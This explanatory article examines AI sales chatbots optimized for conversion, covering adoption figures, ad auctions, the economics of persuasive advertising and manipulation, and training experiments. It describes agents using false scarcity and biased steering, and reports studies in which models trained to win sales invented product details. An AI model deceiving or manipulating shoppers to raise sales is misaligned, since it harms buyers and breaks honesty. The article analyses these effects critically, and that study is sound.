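# Society-wide effects of AI sales conversations optimized for conversion

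## What conversion-optimized conversations are and how widely they are used

A conversion-optimized conversation is an exchange between a shopper and an AI system that its operator has adjusted to make a sale more likely. The system is usually a chatbot built on a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT. A conversion is a visitor doing what the seller wants, which usually means buying but can also mean booking a room or leaving a phone number. The conversion rate, the share of visits that end this way, is low. *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites* (Kaiser and Schulze, 2026) found an average of about 3.3% across 973 online shops. Sellers have long tested page layouts, photographs and prices to raise this rate. With AI conversations, they can also test what a salesperson would say, adapted to each customer.

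In a hypothetical example, a visitor to an online coffee machine shop opens the chat window late one evening and asks whether the $400 model is hard to clean. The shop's software passes her question to a language model, along with the catalogue, stock levels, her earlier page views and instructions from the marketing team. The reply explains the cleaning and ends with a question about how many people in the house drink coffee. She answers that four do, and the next reply recommends a $520 machine with a larger tank. When she says she wants to think about it, the chatbot offers free delivery until midnight, and she buys the machine. The seller's database records the exchange as seven messages and one $520 order. It has no field for whether she would have bought a machine anyway, perhaps from another shop, or whether she still likes it months later.

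The coffee shop's chatbot is a sales agent, an AI system that talks to shoppers on behalf of one merchant. People wouldn't expect it to send her to a rival. A platform assistant recommends among many merchants, some of whom may pay its operator. ChatGPT is one now that its maker, OpenAI, sells advertising in it. A buying agent chooses or buys on behalf of the shopper. Muse, an assistant that Meta released in September 2026, does this across many shops.

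Some products fit more than one of these categories. Amazon's assistant, Alexa for Shopping, represents one store, but that store hosts outside merchants and sells them advertising, so the assistant is partly a platform assistant too. Whom an agent serves also matters to the businesses it deals with. Amazon blocked Muse from its site in September, and Herrera (2026), in *Amazon CEO says shopping agents like Meta's Muse 'not great'*, points to one commercial reason for Amazon to worry, which is that buying agents bypass the pages where it shows people ads, a key source of its profit.

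### How an agent comes to be optimized

The easiest method is to instruct the model to sell. Operators write standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation, and adding a sentence or two can greatly change what people choose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 frequent e-book readers chose a book from a real catalogue in which the researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored. When a chatbot only placed sponsored books first in its recommendations, 26.8% of participants picked one. When the researchers also instructed the model to nudge people toward those books, 61.2% did. The researchers did not retrain any of the five models they tested, and the results did not differ significantly between models.

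Fine-tuning changes the model itself. A seller with thousands of old chats can label each by whether the customer bought, then train the model to imitate the chats that ended in a sale. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the salesperson's words more probable at each point in those chats. But whether someone buys depends as much on the customer as on the conversation. Someone who arrives ready to buy will do so after almost any reply, so the model learns partly from replies that had no effect on the sale.

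Preference training works on single replies. The developer collects pairs of replies to similar messages, marks one of each pair as better, and trains the model to favor replies like it. In ordinary chatbot development, human raters often do the marking, but a seller can instead use sales records to favor replies that preceded a purchase. In a common version, a second model learns to give each reply a score r, such that the probability of reply A being marked better than reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Further training then pushes the chatbot toward high-scoring replies. If purchases determined which replies were marked better, r is an estimate of how well a reply sells. Assigning credit is difficult because a purchase comes after many turns, and the developer has to decide which of them led to it.

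An A/B test requires no training. The seller randomly sends half its visitors to version A of the agent and half to version B, keeps whichever sells more, and repeats. Random assignment splits the visitors who were already ready to buy about evenly between the versions, so they don't bias the comparison. The method needs many visitors, however. Suppose A converts 3.3% of visitors and B converts 3.6%. With 10,000 visitors on each side, the gap of 0.3 percentage points has a standard error of about 0.26, so it could easily be due to chance. With 100,000 on each side, the standard error falls to about 0.08 and B's lead is clear. A large platform can therefore find and keep small advantages that the coffee shop could not detect.

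Version B may have won because it explained the cleaning better or because it hinted that stock was running out, and the order count doesn't show which. Orders are a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that a company optimizes in place of what people value. A company that optimizes for orders can end up with a misleading agent even if no one there asked for one.

### Persuasion and manipulation

The coffee chatbot informs the visitor when it tells her that the tank holds 1.8 litres. It persuades her with an accurate reason when it adds, truthfully, that a household of four would refill a tank that size every other day and the smaller one daily. It steers her when it moves her toward an option because that option benefits the seller or platform, for example by putting the shop's own brand first because the margin is higher and leaving out a cheaper machine that would suit her equally well.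 It manipulates her when it deceives her or bypasses her judgment, for example by claiming that two machines are left when the warehouse holds four hundred.

Steering is defined by the shop's motive and manipulation by its method, so one message can be both, and a shop can steer customers using only true statements. The midnight deadline on free delivery is harder to classify because it depends on whether the shop really ends the offer then. If it does, the chatbot gave the customer useful information, but if the offer returns every morning, the chatbot gave her a false reason to hurry.

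*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) treats rational persuasion and manipulation as two kinds of persuasion. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. Deception is only one form of manipulation, since a seller can also play on someone's fears without creating a false belief. The paper defines a manipulative output by its likely effect, whether or not anyone intended it, so the definition suits a sales agent selected by an A/B test.

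They also concede that the distinction is "hard to sustain in practice". Their example is a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and shames a client about their body in the same session. A sales chat can mix methods in the same way, so anyone counting manipulative conversations will have to make judgment calls. Rational persuasion doesn't guarantee a good result either, because a person can reason well from incomplete facts and still come to harm. They argue that AI is different because it can adjust its approach to each reply and work in small steps over a long exchange, in far more conversations than people could review.

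### How many people use them

Most adoption figures come from companies that benefit when the figures look large. Amazon counted more than 400 million customers who used Alexa for Shopping in the year to October 2026 (Constantin, *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*, 2026). The assistant also changes delivery instructions and answers questions about refunds, so an unknown share of that use is unrelated to selling. About half of the people with Walmart's app have tried its assistant, Sparky, according to *FAQ on AI shopping assistants*, an overview by the market-research firm EMARKETER.

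Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts that US customers who use the assistant spend 50% more per order than those who do not, and Walmart's chief executive, John Furner, put the figure at 35% for Sparky. Both figures compare different people. Someone choosing a washing machine has more reason to open a chat than someone reordering toothpaste, and would have spent more even without it.

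Buying agents are at an earlier stage. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse and that over a quarter of its users shopped with it, as Herrera reported. That would be about 2.5 million shoppers if everyone who set it up used it. Jassy said few customers shop through outside agents because the experience is "still not great". Each man has a business reason for his emphasis. In December 2025, before Muse existed, EMARKETER forecast that checkouts on AI platforms would make up 0.1% of US online retail sales in 2026.

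The best-documented figures on chatbots sending shoppers to stores are older and smaller. Kaiser and Schulze had access to the shops' web analytics through a data company that employs one of them, and found that unpaid links from ChatGPT brought in less than 0.2% of visits by mid-2025. Their method misses some of ChatGPT's influence because it credits each purchase to the last link the buyer clicked, so a person who takes ChatGPT's advice and types in the shop's address the next day counts as a direct visitor. Kaiser and Schulze also cite an estimate by Chatterji and colleagues that only 2.1% of ChatGPT conversations involve products a person could buy.

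OpenAI started selling ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns by 21 October, and that the ads were available in 89 countries, with an audience of 1.2 billion weekly users. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* puts the number of countries at 83 and the number of advertisers in late August at 20,000. Not all of those users see ads, because OpenAI excludes Plus, Pro and Business subscribers and anyone it identifies as under 18, according to *Ads in ChatGPT*, its guide for advertisers.

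Revenue from ChatGPT ads has grown quickly from a small base. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put the annualized run rate, meaning recent revenue stretched to a full year, at $1 billion on 31 August. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, gave $2 billion for the weeks before the holidays and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). She cautioned that the higher figure extrapolates from one peak shopping day, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI шукає нові джерела прибутку на тлі уповільнення зростання доходів* (2026), so the $2 billion figure is safer to use. It is about 4% of OpenAI's total run rate, which Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026) puts at roughly $50 billion, citing a Wall Street Journal report.

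The ads appear below ChatGPT's answers. According to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026), a language model interprets what the user wants across several turns of the conversation, and an auction picks the ad. The auction weights each bid by relevance and uses second-price rules, so the winner pays only enough to stay ahead of the runner-up. In the textbook form, a $3 bid with a relevance score of 0.8 (3 × 0.8 = 2.4) beats a $4 bid with a score of 0.5 (4 × 0.5 = 2.0). The winner pays $2.50, the bid at which it would tie with the runner-up (2.5 × 0.8 = 2.0).

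Advertisers can also have OpenAI optimize their ads for conversions. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Conversion-Optimized Campaigns*, the advertiser picks one event, such as an order or a sign-up, and bids what that event is worth to it. OpenAI then favors clicks likely to lead to that event but still charges per click. If an order is worth $100 and 3% of clicks lead to one, a click is worth about $3. On this description, OpenAI optimizes which ad appears and when, but does not change the wording of the answer. This is a narrower kind of influence than the one tested by Salvi and colleagues, who instructed the model to persuade.

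Some contracts tie payment to results. Digiday's *OpenAI turns on cost-per-action ads inside ChatGPT* reports that selected advertisers can pay only when a user takes a specific action, such as making a purchase. According to *Building outcome-based pricing for Fin for Sales*, published by Intercom, the company charges $0.99 per support case resolved by its customer-service agent, Fin, and $10 per qualified sales lead, with the client deciding what "qualified" means. *How Much Does Intercom Fin Cost in 2026?* (Abbas, 2026) notes that the billable support cases include conversations in which the customer stopped replying for 24 hours. Abbas works for a competitor and so has a reason to emphasize this, but under such a definition a vendor could earn the same fee from a satisfied customer and from one who gave up.

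### From one conversation to a whole market

Suppose a proper A/B test shows that the coffee shop's agent raises conversion from 3.3% to 4%, or seven extra orders per thousand visits. Without the agent, some of those buyers would have gone to a rival (diversion), some would have bought nothing (market expansion), and some would have bought from the same shop a week later. The shop's records look the same in all three cases. Multiplying the seven orders by the number of shops in the country would count diverted sales as gains without subtracting the rivals' losses.

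The book experiment shows that persuasion can greatly increase demand for promoted products without detectably changing total demand. The share of participants choosing a sponsored title rose from 22.4% with an ordinary search page to 61.2% with persuasion. Participants could then keep their book or take a dollar instead, and the share who kept it ranged from 30.3% to 38.7% across all conditions, with no significant differences. This is only weak evidence that total demand was unchanged. The experiment could have missed a real change of several percentage points, since even a spread of eight points was not significant, and giving up a dollar for a book is a poor proxy for household spending decisions.

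Widespread use also changes the conditions under which these agents are tested. A trial compares shoppers who do and don't meet the agent, while rival sellers, prices and public expectations stay roughly the same. Once most shops run such agents, competitors respond, and shoppers may grow warier. Salvi and colleagues saw a small version of this wariness when they revealed which books the chatbot had promoted. The share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion conditions.

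Small trials can also miss harms. If a misleading reply cost each shopper $3 a year, few would complain, and an experiment with two thousand people would probably not detect the loss, but across 400 million customers it would total $1.2 billion. Other losses fall outside the seller's data. A shopper who feels cheated by one store's chatbot may stop believing accurate answers from another's, and the second store, which had no part in the trial, loses the sale.

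## Economic theory: which effects add up and which cancel out

Economists have long studied how one seller's gains differ from those of the whole market, mostly in work on advertising. Their models can't give the size of the effects of AI sales conversations, but they help show when an effect grows, shrinks or reverses as more sellers adopt the same tool.

### One seller's gain and the market's gain

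In a hypothetical market, ten shops each sell 100 kettles a month and make $20 on each one, buying it for $30 and selling it for $50. One shop adopts a sales agent that costs $60 a month, and its sales rise to 110. Of the ten extra sales, eight are diverted from the other nine shops and two are market expansion. The shop earns $200 more, pays $60 for the agent and comes out $140 ahead. Its rivals lose $160 on the eight diverted sales, so the ten shops as a group are already $20 worse off.

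The other nine shops then adopt agents that work equally well. Each shop now takes eight customers from its rivals and loses eight to them, so it ends up with about 102 sales. The two extra sales bring in $40, but the agent still costs $60. Yet no shop wants to drop its agent, because it would still lose eight customers to the others and fall to 92 sales. An A/B test at this point would again show that the agent adds ten sales. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because each shop makes its own best choice and all of them end up poorer.

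The result depends on how many of the ten extra sales come from rivals:

| Extra sales taken from rivals (of ten) | Sales per shop once all adopt | Change in each shop's monthly profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | +$140 |
| 5 | 105 | +$40 |
| 8 | 102 | −$20 |
| 10 | 100 | −$60 |

A shop that adopts alone gains $140 in every row. The figure of 102 is approximate because the market would expand by less than two sales per shop if all ten agents pursued the same few undecided people. The example also holds prices fixed, unlike the models below. Part of the $60 may be profit for the agent's supplier, which is a transfer between businesses. Only the computing and labor are used up.

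So far the example leaves out the buyers. Suppose the two new customers at each shop value a kettle at $70. They gain $20 each by paying $50, which more than makes up for the shop's $20 loss. If they value it at only $40, they lose $10 each, and the buyers and shop together are $40 worse off. If they value it at $20, which is less than the shop paid for it, together they are $80 worse off. The shop receives the same $50 per kettle in all three cases.

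Diverted sales cancel out across the market, but they still affect buyers. If the agents move eight people per shop to kettles worth $5 more to each of them, buyers gain $40 per shop, and if the kettles are worth $5 less, buyers lose the same amount. These gains and losses add up across the market, as do the agents' costs.

### Which preferences count

These sums depend on what the kettle is worth to the buyer, which a sales conversation may change. Economists disagree about what such a change means. *The Economic Analysis of Advertising* (Bagwell, 2003) traces the dispute through the twentieth century. On the persuasive view, which dominated until about 1950, advertising alters tastes and makes similar products seem different, so customers care less about price and prices rise. On the informative view, which economists of the Chicago School developed in the 1960s, advertising tells people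 which products exist, what they cost and how good they are, so customers can compare more offers and competition increases.

Alfred Marshall had made a related distinction by 1919, between "constructive" advertising that informs buyers and "combative" advertising that only moves them from one firm to another. On another view, called the complementary view, advertising adds to the enjoyment of a product, for example by giving it prestige. Bagwell concludes from the empirical research that no single view holds in all settings.

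The best-known attempt to settle the welfare question on the persuasive view is a 1978 article by Avinash Dixit and Victor Norman. Suppose a seller without rivals has 100 customers, advertises slightly more, and can then charge $1 more. It collects an extra $100 from people who were buying anyway. The seller counts this as profit, but for society it is only a transfer from buyers. In Bagwell's notation, the change in welfare is roughly

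ΔW ≈ ΔΠ − D × ΔP,

where ΔΠ is the change in the seller's profit, D is the number of units it already sold and ΔP is the price rise. A seller that maximizes profit keeps advertising until the last step adds nothing, so at that point ΔΠ is about zero and society loses about $100. Dixit and Norman concluded that a monopolist does too much of any advertising that raises its price.

They argued that this holds whether one judges buyers by their tastes before or after the advertising, as long as one uses the same tastes on both sides of the comparison. The choice of tastes changes only the value of the additional units sold, and for a small increase in advertising that difference is tiny.

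Franklin Fisher and John McGowan criticized the fixed standard in 1979, arguing that existing customers may enjoy a product more after it is advertised. Suppose a woman valued a perfume at $60 before a campaign and $65 after it, and the price rose from $50 to $51. Dixit and Norman would count a loss of $1, while Fisher and McGowan would count a gain of $4. Shapiro (1980), in *Advertising and Welfare*, objected that Dixit and Norman's argument fails when there is more than one consumer, because it assumes that the people who would value the product most after the advertising were already buying it. The argument therefore leaves out the gain when an advertisement brings the product to someone new who turns out to value it highly.

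In 1993, Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy treated advertising as a good that people consume along with the product. On their assumptions, a monopolist advertises too little whenever advertising lowers the product's price or leaves it unchanged, because buyers keep part of the benefit. It may advertise too little even when the price rises.

The two sides therefore differ over whether a higher willingness to pay is itself a benefit. Suppose the visitor to the online coffee machine shop would pay at most $450 for the larger machine before the chat and $560 after it, and she buys it for $520. She loses $70 by her earlier valuation but gains $40 by her later one. If the chatbot correctly explained that a household of four needs the larger tank, the later valuation is the one to use because it rests on better information. If the chatbot falsely claimed a shortage, the earlier valuation is the better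 guide.

### Why competition may leave deception in place

An honest shop can't always win business by warning customers about its rivals' tricks. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) shows when this fails. In its example, a hotel room costs $100 to supply. Guests who don't think ahead spend $20 on extras such as parking and phone calls, which cost the hotel nothing to provide. Competition pushes the advertised room price down to $80, and the hotel breaks even.

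A rival hotel now truthfully advertises that its rooms cost $100 and its extras are free. Guests who hear this learn that the first hotel's extras are a trap, and that they can avoid it by bringing a mobile phone and taking a taxi. The inconvenience is worth $10 to them, so the first hotel's $80 room effectively costs them $90, which is still less than $100. The rival has paid to educate the first hotel's customers without gaining any of them, an effect Gabaix and Laibson call the "curse of debiasing".

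In the general version, some guests are myopic, meaning they ignore hidden prices when choosing a hotel, and the rest are sophisticated. Let e be the cost of avoiding the extras and p̄ the most a hotel can charge for them. Hidden prices can persist when the myopic share exceeds e/p̄, which here is 10/20, or one half. If 60% of guests are myopic, extras bring in an average of $12 per guest, so competition lowers the room price to $88. Myopic guests then pay $108, while sophisticated guests pay $88 and bear $10 of inconvenience, for a total cost of $98.

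Hotels make no extra profit from the scheme, because competition forces them to pass the money on to guests through cheaper rooms. The harm is a transfer from myopic guests to sophisticated ones, plus an average of $4 per guest in wasted effort to avoid extras that cost nothing to supply.

Carl Shapiro argued in 1995 that competing manufacturers would eliminate such pricing by advertising a lower total cost. His argument works if informed customers then prefer the honest firm. In the hotel example they don't, because they can easily avoid the extras and keep the subsidized room. Experience helps somewhat, and Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that bank customers pay fewer add-on fees the longer they hold an account. But new customers keep arriving, people forget, and firms invent new fees. A seller that A/B tests its sales agent could invent new fees faster.

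In *Phishing for Phools* (2015), Akerlof and Shiller argue more broadly that sellers will exploit psychological weaknesses and ignorance as long as doing so is profitable. If a scrupulous seller leaves a profitable trick unused, someone else will always be willing to use it unless regulators intervene, as a CFA Institute review of the book explains. Akerlof and Shiller call the outcome a phishing equilibrium, where "phishing" means getting people to do things that serve the "phisherman" and not themselves. Advertisers don't need any insight into psychology to bring it about, because they can find out what works by statistical testing.

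A critical review from the Cato Institute objects that people who are responsible for their own bargaining get better at it, and that regulators can be fooled too. It also credits Akerlof and Shiller's book with recognizing the groups that fight back, such as the publisher of *Consumer Reports*. Akerlof and Shiller's conclusion holds only if people's weaknesses last and no one can earn more by correcting them than by exploiting them. The hotel example meets the second condition, but many markets may not.

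### When the seller knows more about the buyer's mistakes

With AI, a platform may also be able to predict which products a particular shopper will misjudge. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2024) models a platform that offers a user one of several products at a time. Each product is either high quality, worth 1 to the user, or low quality, worth 0, and the user learns about its quality by using it. A high-quality product never produces bad news, while an ordinary low-quality one eventually does. Some low-quality products are "glossy" at first because an attractive feature or a delayed cost hides the bad news for a while.

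As long as no bad news arrives, the user grows more confident and the platform raises the price to match. Suppose she initially thinks a product has an even chance of being good, so she pays 0.50, and that half of all bad products are glossy. If months pass without a problem, she rules out the bad products that aren't glossy, and her estimate rises toward 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or about 0.67. That estimate is correct on average, but if the platform picked this product for her because it was glossy, she is paying about 0.67 for something worth nothing.

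In this model, before AI, the platform knows no more than the user and offers whatever she thinks is best. With data on similar users, it can tell which products are glossy, meaning that they are bad but the user won't notice at first. The platform can gain by selling her a glossy product before she notices, but she will eventually find out, which is a reason to offer something else. When gloss fades quickly, the platform offers something else, and both it and users gain from the data. When gloss lasts, the platform sells glossy products and users lose. Adding products can then make users even worse off, because the platform has more glossy ones to choose from.

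For a coffee machine, the question is roughly whether a weak pump fails within the return period or two years later. A two-week A/B test on orders would miss the later failure.

Acemoglu and colleagues also assume that users don't realize what the platform knows. If users did, they might treat any surprising recommendation as a sign of manipulation. The platform then couldn't use its information to manipulate them, but it also couldn't use it to steer them away from a bad product.

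### Targeted persuasion and prices

The kettle example kept the price at $50, but *Flexible Demand Manipulation* (Dai and Koh, 2024) lets the price change. It studies a seller without competitors and a persuader who can choose exactly whose valuation to raise and by how much, an extreme version of what a sales agent could do by adapting to each shopper.

In their main example, people's valuations are spread evenly over a range, here taken as $0 to $100, and the product costs nothing to make. Without advertising, the most profitable price is $50. Half the people buy, and the average consumer gain, counting those who don't buy, is $12.50. If advertising has to raise all valuations by the same amount, the most profitable price is about $57. If the seller can target its persuasion, the price is about $82.

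Normally a seller that raises its price loses the buyers who value the product at slightly less than the new price. With targeting, it can lift exactly those people up to the price and spend nothing on anyone who would have paid anyway. In units of $100, suppose that raising someone's valuation from x to y costs 2(y − x)², which is the cost that produces the $57 price above. If the seller persuades everyone with a valuation between u and the price p, its profit is

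p(1 − u) − (2/3)(p − u)³.

This is largest when p is about 0.82 and u is about 0.18. People who originally valued the product at as little as $18 now pay $82 for it. Judged by original valuations, the average person in the market goes from gaining $12.50 to losing about $19. Dai and Koh describe consumers as "doubly hurt" because those who would have bought anyway pay more and others buy against their own interests.

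The same power could lower prices. If someone who wanted to help consumers controlled the persuasion, they could persuade people to buy at a low price, which would give the seller a reason to charge that price. In the example, the price would fall to about $27. The persuaded buyers would still lose, judged by what they originally thought the product was worth, but people who already wanted it would gain more. Dai and Koh find that a ban on targeting or a tax on advertising can only reduce the harm, while carefully designed limits on who may be persuaded, and by how much, can leave consumers better off than they would be with no advertising.

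The $82 price depends on the seller controlling the persuasion and having no rivals. A shop selling the same product for $60 would undercut it, unless the persuasion had also convinced buyers that the two products were different.

### Platforms, rankings and AI shoppers

Many sales conversations will take place on platforms that decide which products a shopper, or a shopper's AI buying agent, gets to see. In economics, tacit collusion is when rivals keep prices high without an explicit agreement. In *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, Affonso (2026) extends the term to a platform and its sellers, who separately learn to exploit the same weaknesses in a buying agent.

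Affonso simulated a platform, six sellers of differing quality and a buying agent. The agent strongly favored products near the top of a list, a bias based on tests of real models. The platform chose how much to rank products by sellers' bids instead of by quality. The sellers chose how much to bid and how aggressively to write their product descriptions. The platform and sellers learned by trial and error over 20,000 rounds, and Affonso ran the simulation 100 times. Affonso measured consumer welfare as the quality of the chosen product minus its price.

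Consumer welfare fell by 27.0% when only the platform learned. It rose by 9.6% when only the sellers learned, because the better sellers had higher margins and could afford more persuasive descriptions. When both learned, welfare fell by 37.1%, more than the 17.4% loss expected from adding the two effects. Once sellers could buy the top position regardless of quality, persuasive descriptions helped worse products, and the worst seller's share of sales rose from 5.5% to 18.6%.

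In a further test, Affonso held the ranking rule fixed. The sellers' tactics helped consumers as long as quality counted for at least a third of the ranking, and did great harm when only bids counted. The result also requires a buying agent that never learns to correct its biases, and the harm disappeared when Affonso removed them.

Shoppers can still choose badly when the AI system makes no errors. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) models an assistant that knows each shopper's preferences perfectly and recommends the two best products. The shopper then gives too much weight to whichever attribute stands out between them, price or quality. In an invented example that fits this model, a shopper without the assistant would buy a $60 vacuum cleaner worth $100 to her, because the only alternative is much worse. With the assistant, she sees the same vacuum,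 now priced at $55, next to one that costs $38 and is worth $75 to her. The price gap is proportionally larger than the quality gap, so price stands out and she buys the cheaper one. Her gain falls from $40 to $37, even though the assistant ranked the products correctly and the first vacuum became cheaper.

Guo and colleagues call this an "alignment paradox". Some shoppers lose in this way while consumers as a group gain. The assistant can also lead to higher prices. A medium-quality product may appear beside a better one for some shoppers and beside a worse one for others, but its maker sets a single price. Cutting that price to win the thrifty shoppers means earning less from the demanding ones, so the maker may keep its price high and leave the thrifty ones to a rival.

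*Platform Recommendation and Competition in Search Markets* (Li, Yu and Zhang, 2026) finds that a platform can raise every price when it tries to help shoppers by recommending cheap products more often. If the platform steers shoppers away from expensive products that might suit them very well, they expect less from further searching and settle sooner for the product in front of them. Sellers then lose fewer customers when they charge more. The effect requires products that differ enough; when products are identical, recommending cheaper ones more often lowers prices.

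Recommending better products had the opposite effect in one of their cases. Every seller cut its price and consumers gained, yet the average amount paid went up because people bought better products. The higher spending per order that Amazon and Walmart report for their assistants could therefore mean that shoppers gained or lost. In another case, a recommendation rule helped consumers while sellers' advertising stayed fixed but harmed consumers once sellers adjusted it, so a short trial would have measured only the benefit.

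### How more conversations could help buyers

One reason for optimism is that information can add up across sellers. In a 1977 model by Gerard Butters, which Bagwell describes, many firms sell an identical product and people learn of a firm only by receiving its advertisement. With an average of one advertisement per person, spread at random, about 37% of people receive none and can't buy. Another 37% receive exactly one and will pay up to what the product is worth to them. The remaining 26% can compare. With an average of two per person, the share who can compare rises to 59%. Firms have to compete for those people on price, so each additional truthful message makes the market more competitive. This depends on messages containing real offers and buyers using them to compare.

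Markets may also produce too little informative advertising, because a seller pays the whole cost of informing people but buyers keep some of the benefit. Creane finds such a shortage in a market of many firms with differentiated products, contrary to earlier models. Business stealing encourages too much advertising, because part of what a seller gains comes out of its rivals' profits. Bagwell concludes that theory alone can't determine which force is stronger when several firms compete. If sales agents mostly answer questions that shoppers would otherwise have given up on, the shortage is the more relevant problem, and cheap conversations would reduce it.

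Better matching can reduce sales. Anand and Shachar (2011), in *Advertising, the matchmaker*, studied advertisements for television shows and found that an informative ad can make a person less likely to choose a show by revealing that it isn't to their taste. A sales agent could do the same by telling a shopper that a machine won't fit under her cupboards. A seller that optimizes for orders has little reason to keep an agent giving such replies, unless it also counts returns or repeat purchases.

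Automated selling might lower prices in some conditions. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, simulated two sellers whose algorithms set both prices and bids for advertising space. In earlier simulations, algorithms that set only prices learned to keep them high. In this simulation, the algorithms also learned to stop bidding against each other, which cut the sellers' costs. When shoppers found searching difficult, this saving was large enough to bring prices below the competitive level.

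Zhao and Berman also examined more than 2,000 search terms on Amazon. Prices were lower where searching appeared to take shoppers a lot of effort and sellers appeared to use algorithms heavily. They inferred both conditions from patterns in the data, so the result is consistent with their explanation but doesn't establish it. It also shows how the kettle shops could escape their dilemma. Algorithms that learned to limit spending on rivalry would save the shops money that otherwise goes to efforts that cancel out.

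Repeat business gives sellers a direct reason to be honest. Suppose a coffee roaster earns $20 per order, and a satisfied customer orders five times. With honest advice, it wins 100 satisfied customers and earns $10,000 over time. With misleading advice, it wins 110 customers who each order only once, and earns $2,200. A mattress shop whose customers buy once a decade has no such later orders to lose, so the 110 sales look better to it. Even the roaster could choose misleading advice if it judged its sales agent by first orders alone.

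Reputation extends this incentive to one-time purchases if shoppers can find out how a shop treated other customers. The incentive is weaker when a firm can profit by using up the trust it has built. Akerlof and Shiller call this "reputation mining", and their main example is the credit-rating agencies that gave high grades to bad mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis.

Trust can also work as a shared resource. Suppose following a chatbot's advice gains a shopper $10 when the advice is honest and costs her $15 when it isn't, and she can't tell which shops are honest. She should follow it only if more than 60% of shops are honest, since 0.6 × $10 equals 0.4 × $15. While 80% are honest, one more shop can start misleading people without visibly reducing trust. Once the share drops below 60%, careful shoppers ignore all chatbots, including the honest ones. If shoppers could tell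 the shops apart, each dishonest shop would lose only its own customers. In theory, the effect on trust therefore depends on whether people blame the particular shop or chatbots in general.

Buying agents might make much of this unnecessary. A midnight deadline would not affect a well-built agent's choice, and the agent could compare total prices, including extras, across hundreds of shops. Guo and colleagues model this as delegation, in which the agent picks the best product and the shopper only approves the purchase, so she never makes the distorted comparison that led to the wrong vacuum cleaner. For some combinations of products, both the platform and consumers as a group gain. Prices can still rise, because an agent that gives quality its full weight lets the maker of a clearly better product charge more for it. These results assume that the agent is accurate and acts in the shopper's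 interest, while Affonso's assume that it has fixed biases others can exploit. Testing is needed to show which assumption is closer to real agents.

Even perfect buying agents may not protect people who don't use them. In the hotel market, suppose agents handle bookings for 70% of guests and cut the cost of avoiding extras from $10 to $2, while the remaining 30% are myopic. By Gabaix and Laibson's formula, hidden prices can then persist as long as more than 2/20, or 10%, of guests are myopic. Extras bring in an average of $6 per guest, so the room costs $94. The total cost is $96 for guests with agents and $114 for guests without them, which is $6 more than myopic guests paid when they were 60% of the market. Hotels have reason to disclose the price of extras and cut it to $2 only when more than nine in ten guests have agents.

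## Training experiments: does learning to sell make models less honest?

In the economic models, sellers adopt tricks because the tricks are profitable. A language model trained to sell might learn them without anyone at the company looking for them. Researchers have tested this by rewarding models for selling and counting their misleading statements before and after training. Almost all of the experiments use language models as simulated customers.

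### The "Moloch's Bargain" experiment

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches. The title is their name for competitive success that sacrifices safe and honest behavior. They used 1,024 product descriptions from Amazon's electronics category for training and another 1,024 for testing. For each product, the model wrote two one-paragraph pitches, reasoning privately before each. Its instructions were to encourage customers to buy "while staying true to the provided description".

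Twenty simulated customers, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, then read both pitches, wrote down their thoughts and had to buy one of the two products. The personas include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*.

El and Zou compared two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the pitch that most customers preferred, and training discards the other. Training lowers a number called the loss, which here is

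L_RFT(θ) = −E[log π_θ(m_y | a)],

where a is the product description, m_y is the winning pitch with its reasoning, and π_θ is the probability that a model with internal numbers θ assigns to that text. E is the average over all products. The loss falls as the winning pitches become more probable.

The second method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what the customers thought:

L_TFB(θ) = L_RFT(θ) − λ E[Σ log π_θ(t_i | a, m_1, m_2)].

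Here t_i is the written reaction of customer i, the sum runs over all 20 customers, and λ, the weight on predicting reactions, is 1. The model can learn from a reaction which part of a pitch worked, which it can't learn from a choice alone. Neither formula has a term for accuracy, so a winning pitch counts the same whether it is true or false. Even the coffee machine shop could afford a training run, since each took only one or two hours on a single graphics processor.

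El and Zou measured honesty by having another model, GPT-4o, check the test pitches for misrepresentation. For example, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention the material. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch mentioned "high-quality materials", and after text feedback it described soft, flexible silicone, which isn't in the product description.

### What the figures support

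The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Those two figures come from different training methods:

| Model and method | Gain in win rate (percentage points) | Misrepresentation before | Misrepresentation after | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | +0.08 | 0.91% | 1.43% | 57.1% |
| Qwen, text feedback | +0.52 | 0.91% | 1.27% | 39.6% |
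| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | +6.26 | 2.28% | 2.41% | 5.7% |
| Llama, text feedback | +5.93 | 2.28% | 2.60% | 14.0% |

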